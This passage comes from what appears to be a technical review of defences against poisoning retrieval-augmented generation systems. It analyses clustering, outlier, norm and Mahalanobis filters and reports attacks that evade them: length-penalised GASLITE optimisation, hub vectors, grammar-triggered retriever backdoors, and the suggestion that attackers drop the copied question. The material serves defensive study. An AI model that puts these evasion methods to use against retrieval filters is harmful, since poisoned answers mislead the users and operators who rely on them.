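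There is also an even stricter condition on the gap between honest and poisoned scores. In the three printed cases, λ is about 0.2. With that weight, even if everything else were as favourable as possible, the poisoned residual would have to be at least 40 times as long as Δ, and the honest shifts would have to agree to within 3 degrees. Such close agreement is hard to imagine in a set that includes a pilot episode, a Gauguin painting and a film about teenage love.

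The filter can succeed even when these conditions do not hold. In the worked example, the poisoned residual has length 12.5 and Δ is 2.83, a ratio of only 4.4, so the theorem does not apply. The filter still removes the poisoned passage.

The guarantee is also a poor guide to when the filter works best. If we use the average of the poisoned residuals, the condition on r₀ requires a ratio of at least 11.25 with one poisoned passage but only 5.8 with three, so three should be easier to handle. In the tests, however, going from one to three raised the attack success rate from 6% to 22%.

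Quan and colleagues also tried subtracting the average of the honest shifts alone, which a real filter could not do because the honest passages aren't identified in advance. This makes the honest average exactly zero, so the theorem cannot apply. Yet ASR with one poisoned passage was 5%, slightly below the usual 6%, so something other than the proof's explanation must account for the filter's success.

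When there is no poison, the average of the honest passages is also zero, so they no longer share a direction away from zero. The geometric median then depends on small imbalances among them, and the filter still deletes the five passages that fit the median least. This could account for some of the lost accuracy on clean sets.

The proof still shows that vectors with certain properties lead to a clean selection, but it does not show that false statements produce such vectors. Quan and colleagues state in a remark that they do not claim this for every false document.

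### Attackers who know the method

Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. In each, the attacker generates 50 candidate passages for a question, runs the filter's early steps on them, and plants the candidate most likely to get past one part of the filter. The attacks target the distance from the geometric median, the length limit in step 4, and the choice of coordinates in step 3.

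The attack success rate (ASR) was 3% to 11%, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack with Mistral. These attackers are assumed not to know the defender's encoder, so they use BGE-M3 as a stand-in, but BGE-M3 is also RAGSentinel's default. If the defender used the default here, the attackers had an exact copy of the encoder and still gained little.

The tests also have the attacker choose among 50 passages from one generator, which is much weaker than writing a passage specifically to lower its score. None of the attacks targets the combined score that decides which passages the filter keeps. In Quan and colleagues' own results on MS MARCO, RobustRAG held the three attacks to a success rate of 3% or 4%, while the rate for RAGSentinel was 7% to 11%. This contradicts their claim that RAGSentinel performs best against all three.

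Quan and colleagues did not test CorruptRAG or DenialRAG. Without a defence, the poisoned passages they used succeeded for 24% to 65% of questions, so they measured RAGSentinel's low attack success rate against weaker single-document attacks than those now available.

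## How can a filter tell coordinated poison from honest passages that agree?

A filter can't tell coordinated poison from honest agreement using embedding vectors alone. A clustering filter deletes passages that agree closely, while an outlier filter like the one by Quan and colleagues keeps them because it assumes most passages are honest. Which choice is right depends on who wrote the passages, and the vectors don't contain that information.

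### Ten passages with two possible histories

Suppose a user asks whether a company has recalled a heater, and the retriever returns ten passages. Six have similar embeddings and report a recall. The other four have scattered embeddings and describe the heater as still for sale.

Perhaps there was no recall, a competitor planted the six reports, and the four scattered passages are honest shop pages and reviews. Or perhaps the recall happened, six newspapers printed the same agency story, and a seller with unsold stock planted the four differently worded passages to hide the recall.

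An encoder computes an embedding only from the text. If the words are the same in both histories, all ten vectors are the same too, so a filter that uses only vectors deletes the same passages in both. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| What the filter deletes | The six are poisoned | The four are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| The tight group of six | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
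| All four scattered passages | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Two of the scattered passages | 0% / 50% | 50% / 0% |
| Half of each, at random | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

More generally, let a filter delete a share x of the six and a share y of the four. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is x − y in one history and y − x in the other, so the two always cancel out. If p is the probability that the six are the poisoned ones, the average difference is:

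p(x − y) + (1 − p)(y − x) = (2p − 1)(x − y)

At p = 0.5, every filter does as well as random deletion. At p = 0.9, deleting the tight group scores 0.8 and deleting the scattered passages scores −0.8. A filter's advantage on such a set therefore depends entirely on p, which describes how attackers and honest writers behave.

The same argument applies to shared wording, key terms and the encoder states that Quan and colleagues use, because these are also calculated from the text. A third possibility is that nobody planted anything. The company may have recalled only the heaters made in one year, in which case all ten passages are honest and deleting any of them is a mistake.

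### When is each assumption reasonable?

Clustering filters assume that attackers plant several similar passages and that honest passages about a question differ. The first assumption fits an attacker who generates text in bulk from one prompt. The second fits a collection like Wikipedia, where one article usually covers each subject, but it fits a news archive much less well.

Outlier filters assume that honest passages outnumber poisoned ones and resemble one another in some measurable way. This is plausible when few people can add documents or when many independent pages cover the subject. It is a poor assumption for an obscure fact recorded on only one page, because a few planted passages can fill most of the retrieved set.

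In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) compared two filters under the same attack. They planted three poisoned passages for each Natural Questions query, and the system retrieved five passages. Their own filter, CoordGuard, deletes a tight group of passages that is relevant to the question, and it left the attack success rate (ASR) at 15%. Their version of SeCon-RAG splits the retrieved set in two and keeps the more consistent part, which was often the poison, and it left ASR at 41%. The published version of SeCon-RAG clusters the whole collection instead of the retrieved set.

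The test favours clustering because all three planted passages reached the top five for 53% of questions, forming a majority. Li and colleagues kept the question and honest evidence fixed and varied only the number of poisoned passages. CoordGuard's attack success rate was 21% with one poisoned passage, 7% with two and 8% with three.

### How often do honest passages look like an attack?

The argument about the ten passages shows that coordinated poison and honest agreement can look identical, but not how often they do. Li and colleagues use the term "benign co-relevance" for honest passages that are similar and relevant to the same question, and measured how well CoordGuard's score separates these passages from an attack.

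CoordGuard first gives each pair of passages a weight: their cosine similarity multiplied by the lower of their two similarities to the question. It links a pair if this weight is more than one median absolute deviation above the median for the set. Linked passages form groups, and each group gets a score:

score = average similarity within the group × average similarity to the question × log(1 + group size)

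One mode deletes the highest-scoring group whenever there is one. The other deletes it only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from questions known to be clean.

The linking rule almost guarantees a group. By definition, half of the pairs lie at least one median absolute deviation from the median, so the rule links at least one pair unless all of those fall below the median. In the tests, the always-delete mode removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, so finding a group is almost no evidence of an attack.

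The score itself is more informative. Li and colleagues report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across seven encoders, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Combining several geometric measures in one classifier raised it by at most 0.015, which suggests that a cleverer formula using the same vectors would not help much.

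The next table shows how much this overlap worsens results on Natural Questions. ASR here covers only questions for which the system retrieved at least one planted passage.

| CoordGuard's mode | Encoder for the filter | Accuracy, no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always delete | e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Always delete | Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Delete only high scores | Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |

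The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 15.5% of these questions correctly with no passages at all. Retrieval therefore added 17.3 points. With the e5 encoder, always deleting the group removed 13.6 of those points. For 80% of the clean questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the deleted group contained the only passages that supported the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1%, so removing copies beforehand would barely help. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. The loss depends heavily on how evidence is spread across a collection, so operators would have to measure it on their own documents.

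Replacing the deleted passages can recover some of the lost accuracy. For clean questions where CoordGuard had deleted an honest group, Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the next most relevant passages. Accuracy rose from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the 21.9% for the same questions with no filter. But the lower-ranked passages in this test could not contain poison. When the researchers put deleted poison into the pool of replacements, the refill usually brought it back.

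The high-score mode can also limit false alarms directly. In one version, the filter compares each question's score with those of 500 clean questions and acts only if the score is in roughly the top 10%. It then deleted passages for 10% of clean questions and 51% of attacked ones. If attackers target one question in a hundred, about 95% of its deletions would still hit clean questions, because there are so many more of them:

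0.01 × 0.51 / (0.01 × 0.51 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 5%

This version also needs information from outside the vectors, namely a set of questions known to be clean. The operator has to collect a new set whenever the retriever, encoder or collection changes.

### What do clustering filters delete when there is no attack?

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean retrieved sets of ten passages. They left some sets unchanged, added near-identical copies of correct passages to others, and added paraphrases of correct passages to the rest.

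| Clean set | Honest passages removed | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed as a group, per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 90% |
| With copies | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 | 90% |
| With paraphrases | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 | 72% |

Copies do little harm because GuardRAG keeps one of each. Paraphrases fall below its threshold for near-duplicates, so they all reach the clustering step, where they form a tight group and GuardRAG removes them all. Jiao and colleagues don't report accuracy without the filter for these sets. But extra passages with the right answer should make a question easier, so the filter probably caused the 18-point drop.

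The averages also put bounds on how many questions lose passages. GuardRAG deletes only groups of at least three passages, so an average of 0.80 deleted passages per question means that it deleted a group for at most 27% of the unchanged sets. It can delete at most nine passages out of ten, because at least one always lies too far from the rest to merge. An average of 3.56 therefore means that it deleted a group for at least 40% of the sets with paraphrases.

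GuardRAG removed 11.4% of honest passages from clean sets, compared with 3% to 10% from sets under the original attack. It deletes only one group per question, which is usually the poison during an attack, but any group it deletes from a clean set is honest. False-positive rates measured only under attack can therefore understate how many honest passages a filter removes in ordinary use, when most questions are clean.

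TrustRAG's first stage has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, with no attack, it removed 12% to 33% of honest passages, and about half without the check on shared wording. That check protects honest passages that agree in substance but use different words, but it would not protect the same article printed in six newspapers.

Deleting passages does not always lower accuracy much. On HotpotQA without an attack, retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 38% to 71%, and accuracy was still 70% after TrustRAG's first stage deleted about a fifth of the passages. GPT-4o's accuracy fell more, from 82% to 76%.

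RAGDefender's rule for one-step questions always deletes at least one passage, because it estimates the number of poisoned passages as the size of either the smaller group (n_min) or the larger group (n − n_min), and neither is ever zero. When most passages in a clean set share the same key terms, the rule uses the larger group's size, so the filter deletes at least half of the set, or at least three passages out of five.

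Kim and colleagues reply that this does little harm in practice. On Natural Questions with no attack, accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and did not measurably change with their other models. They also report that the filter kept the passage known to contain the answer 97% of the time, compared with the 80% expected if it deleted one of five passages at random.

But each of their sets has only one passage known to contain the answer, and that passage is unlikely to have a close neighbour. A set with several honest passages that give the same answer would be a harder test, because they are likely to form the most similar pairs, which the filter deletes first.

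### Honest texts that naturally cluster

The standard test sets contain few groups of honest, nearly identical passages, but many collections in real use are full of them. Newspapers reprint agency stories with a new headline and a few cuts. Manuals for related products repeat whole pages and change only a model number or a measurement. Companies keep old versions of policies next to the current one.

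Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how often two honest passages on the same topic reach a given cosine similarity. With the E5 encoder, 12.1% of pairs reached 0.90, 1.8% reached 0.95 and 0.2% reached 0.99. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so if all ten were on one topic, a threshold of 0.90 would flag about five honest pairs per question and 0.95 would flag nearly one. A threshold of 0.99 would flag about one honest pair every eleven questions, but it caught only 2% of the poisoned groups that they had deliberately varied.

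Successive versions of a document are especially hard to filter because they can be honest and still disagree. Suppose five old editions of a manual give a safe pressure of 40 units and the new edition, rewritten throughout, gives 30. An outlier filter would probably delete the new edition, while a clustering filter would delete the five old ones. Deleting the old editions helps here, but it would be wrong if the new edition were a forgery.

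If the new edition changes only the number, its embedding may be almost identical to those of the old editions. A step that removes near-duplicates, like GuardRAG's, then keeps whichever edition the retriever ranked highest, regardless of date. An attacker who copies the manual and changes the number creates the same situation.

Filters that scan a whole collection face a similar difficulty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CleanBase* that wrongly deleting honest passages from a collection does little harm because their content is redundant. That may well be true of reprinted news, but the argument is less convincing for the questions in Li and colleagues' tests whose only supporting passages were in the deleted group.

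### Information that could break the tie

In the heater example, knowing where the passages came from would help. If the six reports are on established newspapers' own websites and the other four come from new accounts, the recall is probably real. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a system that checks the origin of documents as they arrive and blocks any without a valid cryptographic signature. Because a signature shows only who submitted a document, not whether it is true, the system also compares numerical claims across sources. This comparison works only while fewer than half of the sources are compromised, so with ten sources it can tolerate four. It again assumes an honest majority, although compromising six separate sources is harder than planting six passages through one.

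Checking sources can also exclude new information. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a filter that admits only documents on an approved list. The filter blocked every poisoned passage, and the attacks that still succeeded used descriptions that the system had extracted from the documents earlier. But an approved list cannot distinguish a forged document from a genuine, unregistered amendment, and users of building regulations particularly need recent amendments. Excluding a genuine amendment did no harm in the test only because, in 14 of 16 cases, its wording still reached the language model through the extracted descriptions.

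Dates have a similar weakness. Six near-identical passages that appear within an hour could be an attack, but news agency stories spread that way too. Dates are more useful for successive versions of a document. A system that also records edition numbers can keep the latest official version instead of guessing from similarity.

Knowing whether the passages' authors worked independently also helps. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reports simulations in which a system combines 16 reports to estimate a quantity. When all 16 came from one piece of evidence, a method that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that tracked their origins. When every report had its own evidence, the figure was 93% for both methods.

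By this standard, six reprints of one agency story count as one piece of evidence, whether the story is true or planted. A system could then keep one copy instead of deleting all six or counting them as six votes. It would also have to trace the four scattered passages to their source, since one seller may have written them all under different names. If it wrongly counted them as four independent sources, the false answer would win four to one.

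The language model's own knowledge is the easiest of these to use, because the system already has the model. On HotpotQA without an attack, TrustRAG's second stage, which uses this knowledge, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 84%. In Li and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions with the much smaller Qwen model, the same stage lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%. Without any passages, GPT-4o could answer 64% of the HotpotQA questions, while Qwen could answer only 15.5% of the Natural Questions ones. The model's knowledge is therefore least useful for the questions that most need retrieval, such as those about a heater recalled last week.

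## Do poisoned passages have unusual vector lengths?

Some poisoned passages have unusual vector lengths, mainly those that software has optimised so that a system using dot-product ranking retrieves them for many different questions. There is little sign of unusual lengths in fluent false passages written for a single question.

Unlike the filters described so far, a length check compares each passage's vector length with the normal range for the collection, so it doesn't need a group of poisoned passages or a mostly clean retrieved set.

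### What a long vector gains

Dot-product ranking orders passages by their norm times their cosine with the question, because the question's norm is the same for every passage.

Suppose the question's vector has length 1, an honest passage's vector has length 1 and cosine similarity 0.8 with the question, and a poisoned passage's vector has length 1.5 and cosine similarity 0.6.

| Ranking rule | Honest passage | Poisoned passage | Ranked first |
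|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.80 | 0.90 | Poisoned |
| Dot product, norms clipped at 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |

Norm clipping shortens every vector that is longer than a limit α and leaves its direction alone:

clipped v = v × min(‖v‖, α) / ‖v‖

A norm threshold removes passages with long vectors instead of shortening the vectors. In the example, a threshold of 1.6 would keep the poisoned passage and leave its vector at full length, so the passage would still rank first.

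When passages are scored by dot product, one whose vector is r times as long as its rivals' needs only 1/r of their cosine similarity to the query to match their scores. The extra length helps most when an attacker wants one passage to come up for many questions, because a single vector can't point towards all of them.

### The original clipping test

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced norm clipping alongside an attack of this kind. The attack starts from a random 50-token passage and replaces one token at a time, for 5,000 steps, to raise the passage's average dot product with a group of training questions. It chooses replacements with HotFlip, a method that uses the retriever's gradients to predict which tokens will raise that average.

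The resulting passages are gibberish, but they work very well against Contriever, a widely used open retriever. When 50 of them were added to the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions, at least one reached the top 20 results for 99.4% of test questions, none of which the attacker had seen. The poisoned passages had much longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages.

The next table shows the effects of clipping. An attack counts as successful here if a planted passage reached the top 20, regardless of what a language model would then answer. Retrieval accuracy was measured on the collection without an attack.

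| Limit on the norm | Attack success | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Near zero (same as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

A limit of 1.75 almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Switching to cosine ranking lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so Contriever's vector lengths evidently contain some useful information.

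Even the loosest limit, a norm of 2.25, lowered top-20 accuracy by 4.3 points, so some useful unpoisoned passages have long vectors too. Clipping doesn't raise any passage's score, so a correct passage can drop out of the top 20 only if its own vector was over the limit. At least 4.3% of the questions therefore had a correct passage with a norm above 2.25. A filter that deleted everything above 2.25 would have removed those passages.

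The paper's printed clipping formula inverts the scaling factor. It multiplies a long vector by its norm divided by the limit, so with a limit of 1, a vector of length 1.5 would grow to 2.25 instead of shrinking to 1. The software presumably used the correct version, because only that version approaches ranking by cosine similarity as the limit approaches zero.

This test is limited evidence about poisoned answers, partly because Zhong and colleagues clipped passages they had optimised for unclipped ranking and did not test an attack optimised for clipping. Gibberish passages may also be retrieved without affecting a language model's answer. When the researchers made each passage open with a fixed sentence of misinformation, ten passages succeeded for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten without that restriction.

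### The gap depends on the retriever

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed the original attack results and then measured vector lengths in a harder setting. Their attacker has no sample questions and optimises each passage towards the average embedding of a group of passages in the collection. They report mean norms for ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments:

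| Retriever | Honest passages | Planted passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.0 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 |

With Contriever, the average planted passage has a vector so long that it needs a cosine of only 0.12 with the question to score as high as an honest passage with a cosine of 0.6. A cosine of 0.12 is an angle of about 83 degrees, almost a right angle. With Dragon+, a newer retriever, the planted passage needs a cosine of 0.56, so its extra length hardly helps.

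Planting poisoned passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage for ArguAna, put a poisoned passage in Contriever's top 20 for more than 80% of questions. The attack had minimal impact on Dragon+. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference in vector length explains why Dragon+ is more robust, but they offer this only as an intuition.

The table also shows that a limit chosen for one retriever is useless for another. Clipping at 1.75 would shorten practically every Dragon+ vector to the same length, which amounts to ranking by cosine similarity. A length check also has to use the retriever's own vectors. HotFlip passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, so a separate filtering encoder may well give them ordinary lengths. If a system rescales its vectors to length 1 before storing them, the stored vectors have no length differences to check.

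### Cosine ranking does not stop optimised attacks

Even when vector length gives no advantage, an attacker can still optimise the vector's direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) built a stronger search method, GASLITE, and tested it on nine retrievers in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. Each planted passage opens with a fixed negative statement, followed by about 100 optimised tokens.

In the main test, the attacker targets questions about one concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and adds ten passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. The attacker sees half of these questions, and the test uses the other half. The table shows the share of test questions for which a planted passage reached the top ten results, averaged over eight concepts.

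| Retriever | Ranking | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 56% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 38% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 27% |

The average is 79% for dot-product retrievers and 52% for cosine retrievers. Much of that gap comes from the two versions of Contriever. Without them, the dot-product average is 58%. Many of these papers test only Contriever, so they will overstate how much attackers rely on long vectors.

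ANCE's vectors may be hard to lengthen because the model's last step is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector's entries and so makes the vectors nearly equal in length. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why other dot-product retrievers, such as mMPNet, are also hard to exploit in this way.

When the attacker knew the exact question, one GASLITE passage ranked first on all nine retrievers for each question tested. Cosine ranking therefore does little to stop an attacker who targets one chosen question.

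### Attackers who keep their vectors short

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a limit on vector length with Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. They set the limit at the length of the longest vector from a clean passage, so that it would delete no clean passages. The limit caught the ordinary GASLITE passages, which had succeeded for 99.9% of questions without it.

They then changed what the attack optimises. The new version subtracts a penalty for length from the similarity it is trying to raise:

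objective = similarity to the target questions − weight × norm of the passage

Increasing the weight of the penalty on vector length shortens the poisoned passages' vectors but weakens the attack. Its success rate fell sharply once the vector length dropped below about 2, which is near the top of the range for clean passages. After filtering, the attack with the penalty still got poisoned passages into the top ten results for 9.6% of questions, compared with about 0% for older attacks.

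The threshold therefore reduced even an informed attacker's success by about nine tenths. That is a good result for a check that takes so little compute, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that further work could improve the attacker's trade-off. The remaining 9.6% is partly due to how they set the limit. A threshold with no false positives lets an attacker use any length up to that of the longest clean passage, and a single odd document can set that maximum. Clipping vectors to a lower maximum length would narrow this range without deleting any passages.

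A fluent version of GASLITE, designed to evade perplexity filters, kept most of the attack's success. But this version was tested on E5 and the short-vector version on Contriever-MS, so the results don't show whether one passage could pass both a perplexity filter and a vector-length check.

### Fluent passages and ordinary lengths

Attackers who only ask a language model to write false passages have no reason to produce long vectors. They don't use the retriever's scores, and a passage about the right subject is often similar enough to the question to be retrieved.

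No study in this section reports vector lengths separately for Zou and colleagues' plain, fluent passages. The closest test is in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, which uses a norm filter as a baseline against three attacks on DPR, another dot-product retriever. One is the optimised version of Zou and colleagues' attack. The other two, Phantom and Adversarial Decoding, make the system refuse questions that contain a trigger word, and Adversarial Decoding uses a language model to keep its text fluent. The table shows how much of the poison the norm filter removed.

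| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, optimised | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Phantom | −2.8% | −1.8% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 0.0% | −2.3% | −1.4% |

The system in this test replaced each deleted passage with another similar one. A negative rate presumably means that the replacements included more poisoned passages than the filter had removed. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the filter also made retrieval slightly worse when there was no attack, so it was deleting useful unpoisoned passages as well as missing nearly all the poisoned ones.

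Perplexity scores identified at least 99.6% of the optimised passages in the same test, so their wording was abnormal even though their vector lengths were not. DPR may also be hard to exploit through vector length. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, 50 planted passages succeeded for only 19% of Natural Questions queries with DPR, compared with 99% with Contriever.

Zhang and colleagues included a norm check among the detection methods in their benchmark of 13 attacks. They found that these methods had a negligible effect on most of the attacks, including the plain version of Zou and colleagues' attack.

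An attacker can also avoid long vectors by tampering with the retriever. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) put grammatical errors into matching questions and passages in a retriever's training data, so that it learned to link ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical text. They then added errors to 10,000 ordinary passages in a collection of 21 million. On SQuAD, another question-answering test set, one of these passages reached the top five for 52% of questions with errors but only 1.5% of correctly written ones.

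Long and colleagues found that the planted passages' norms were hard to distinguish from those of clean Wikipedia passages. This is expected, because the passages are ordinary text with small mistakes and the attack works through the altered retriever. But they say they computed the norms with GPT-2, a general language model, and only the retriever's own norms affect the ranking. If that description is accurate, the test doesn't show whether a filter using the retriever's vectors would detect the planted passages.

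### Allowing for the shape of the collection

A norm measures a vector's distance from zero and ignores its direction. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average of a reference set, relative to how much the set varies in each direction. The squared distance is:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the reference embeddings. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

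Suppose the reference vectors are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 0.04 along the second, and no correlation between the two. The formula then becomes:

s(x) = x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.04

A passage at (3, 0) is 3 units from the centre and scores 2.25. A passage at (0, 1) is 1 unit from the centre but scores 25, because reference passages vary little in that direction. A norm check would flag the passage at (3, 0), while Mahalanobis distance would flag the one at (0, 1).

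Σ is hard to estimate. If embeddings have 768 entries and the reference set has fewer than 769 documents, some directions show no variation, and the formula divides by zero. Even with more documents, the smallest variances are unreliable, and dividing by them magnifies their errors.

Xian and colleagues deal with this by shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

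Σ_β = (1 − β) × S + β × (Tr(S)/d) × I

Tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d entries, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, β = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.04 to 3.80 and 0.24. The passage at (0, 1) then scores 4.2 instead of 25, which is still higher than the 2.4 for the passage at (3, 0). With β = 1, the score would depend only on straight-line distance.

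Light shrinkage worked best in their tests. The detection rate was 99% with β between 0.001 and 0.01, and 95% to 98% with β = 0.2. They recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-back data.

### Near-perfect detection in medical collections

Xian and colleagues designed the filter to counter their own attack, which copies a medical question and adds text after it. The added text included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and false passages from Zou and colleagues' attack on general-knowledge questions. They tested all 225 combinations of three medical collections, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of added text. They also ran the attack on legal questions, with similar success.

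The defender needs a reference set of clean documents associated with the questions they want to protect. The filter flags a document if it scores above the 95th percentile of the reference scores. The table shows the detection rates in the medical collections.

| Retriever | Norm check | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| MedCPT, trained on biomedical searches | Under 50% | Over 98% |
| Specter, trained on scientific papers | Under 50% | Over 98% |
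| Contriever | Over 95% | About the same |

The filter also caught more than 95% of the passages from Zou and colleagues' attack.

The threshold is set so that 5% of the reference documents score above it. The sample of PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, has about two million documents. If new, unpoisoned documents scored above the threshold at the same rate, the filter would wrongly flag about 100,000 in a collection of that size.

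It is less clear why the norm check worked with Contriever. Xian and colleagues suggest that Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, so the check detects a difference in text length. Their averages don't fit this explanation well. Questions from BioASQ, one of their datasets, average 17 tokens and have a norm of about 2.1. The textbook passages retrieved for them have a norm of about 1.6 (calculated from the reported dot product of 1.02 and angle of 72 degrees), although passages in that collection average about 182 tokens. Perhaps Contriever gives questions long vectors, and the copied question lengthens the planted document's vector. But MedCPT also gives questions longer vectors than the passages retrieved for them, at about 11 and 9, and the norm check failed with that model.

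### What the filter may be detecting

The copied question could also explain why Mahalanobis distance works. In these collections, unpoisoned passages are often far from the question, at around 70 degrees with Contriever. A document that begins with the exact question is close to it, in a direction where few reference documents lie. The filter may therefore be detecting the copied question, whether or not the rest of the document is false.

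*Ranking Is Not Deciding* argues that near-perfect detection like this is not evidence of a more general ability if every poisoned passage contains the question word for word, or if poisoned passages differ in length from nearly all clean ones. Every document in Xian and colleagues' attack contains the question, as do the standard passages from Zou and colleagues' attack. A fair test would use planted documents that omit the question and match the rest of the collection in length.

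Legitimate pages, such as medical FAQs and exam guides, can also contain the exact question. If the reference set has few such pages, the filter is likely to flag them, even though they may be the most useful pages in the collection.

The most relevant later evidence about attackers who know the filter comes from image recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests Mahalanobis distance as a detector of heavily altered images, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal ones. The detector caught every altered image when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker added a tiny penalty for Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective, detection fell to 0% and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

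That attack corresponds closely to GASLITE's penalty on vector length, but it lost almost none of its success, while GASLITE lost most. This may be partly because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but has to change text a whole token at a time. The image result therefore suggests that Mahalanobis filters might fail on text, but it doesn't measure how well they work there. Xian and colleagues did not test attackers who try to lower their documents' scores, and the easiest way to try would be to drop the copied question.

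## Can geometry expose a passage that is retrieved for too many questions?

Counting how often each passage is retrieved can expose an attack on many questions, because such an attack depends on passages that are retrieved unusually often. It does little to detect a false passage written for one question, and it also flags legitimate passages that are often retrieved.

A hub is a passage that the retriever returns for an unusually large number of different questions. To find hubs, an operator runs a sample of questions through the retriever and counts how many times each passage appears in the top k results. Q questions produce Q × k results, so the average count across N passages is Q × k / N. With 10,000 questions, a k of 10 and a million passages, the average is 0.1, so a passage returned for 50 questions has 500 times the average count.

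### Why honest collections contain hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. They measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few values are far above the rest. The skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. In most of the 50 real data sets they examined, including collections of text, the counts were skewed in the same direction.

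Hubs arise because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others. If μ is the centre and V is the average squared distance of the points from it, then for any point x:

average squared distance from x to the points = ‖x − μ‖² + V

For a typical point, ‖x − μ‖² is about V, so the total is about 2V, compared with V for a point exactly at the centre. In three dimensions this advantage hardly matters, because most points have a few neighbours much closer than average. In hundreds of dimensions nearly all distances are close to the average, so a slightly more central point can be a near neighbour of many others.

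The centre of a real collection is almost empty, which attackers can exploit. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted vectors there equal in number to 1% of the collection, and these took about 30% of the places in the top-ten results. Because text collections have many topics, each with its own centre, Li and colleagues also spread the vectors over the centres of more than 3,000 clusters. The planted vectors then took 77% of the places on HotpotQA with Contriever. This attacker supplies vectors directly, for example by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings, whereas an attacker who can only submit text has to find words whose embedding falls close to a centre.

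### Which attackers need a hub?

An attacker who wants to reach 10,000 questions with ten passages needs at least one passage that is retrieved for 1,000 or more of them. To avoid creating such a hub, the attacker must write many more passages.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created a deliberate hub by slightly altering the pixels of one image so that its embedding moved towards the average embedding of 100 sample captions. In a collection of 5,000 images, it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. But these searches matched captions to images, and the encoder places the two in separate regions. When the queries were also images, the deliberate hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural one in the least vulnerable case. Searching text with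 text may be closer to searching images with images.

A passage aimed at one question does not usually become a hub. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted 40 to 60 passages made with Zou and colleagues' method and tested 5,000 new questions on the same topic. In a collection of 10,000 documents, at least one planted passage was retrieved for 90.8% of the new questions. With 100,000 documents, this fell to 9.6% because there were more clean documents to fill each place in the results. A sample of questions on all topics may include none close to the target, in which case the planted passage is never retrieved, like most clean passages.

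### Four tests in one scanner

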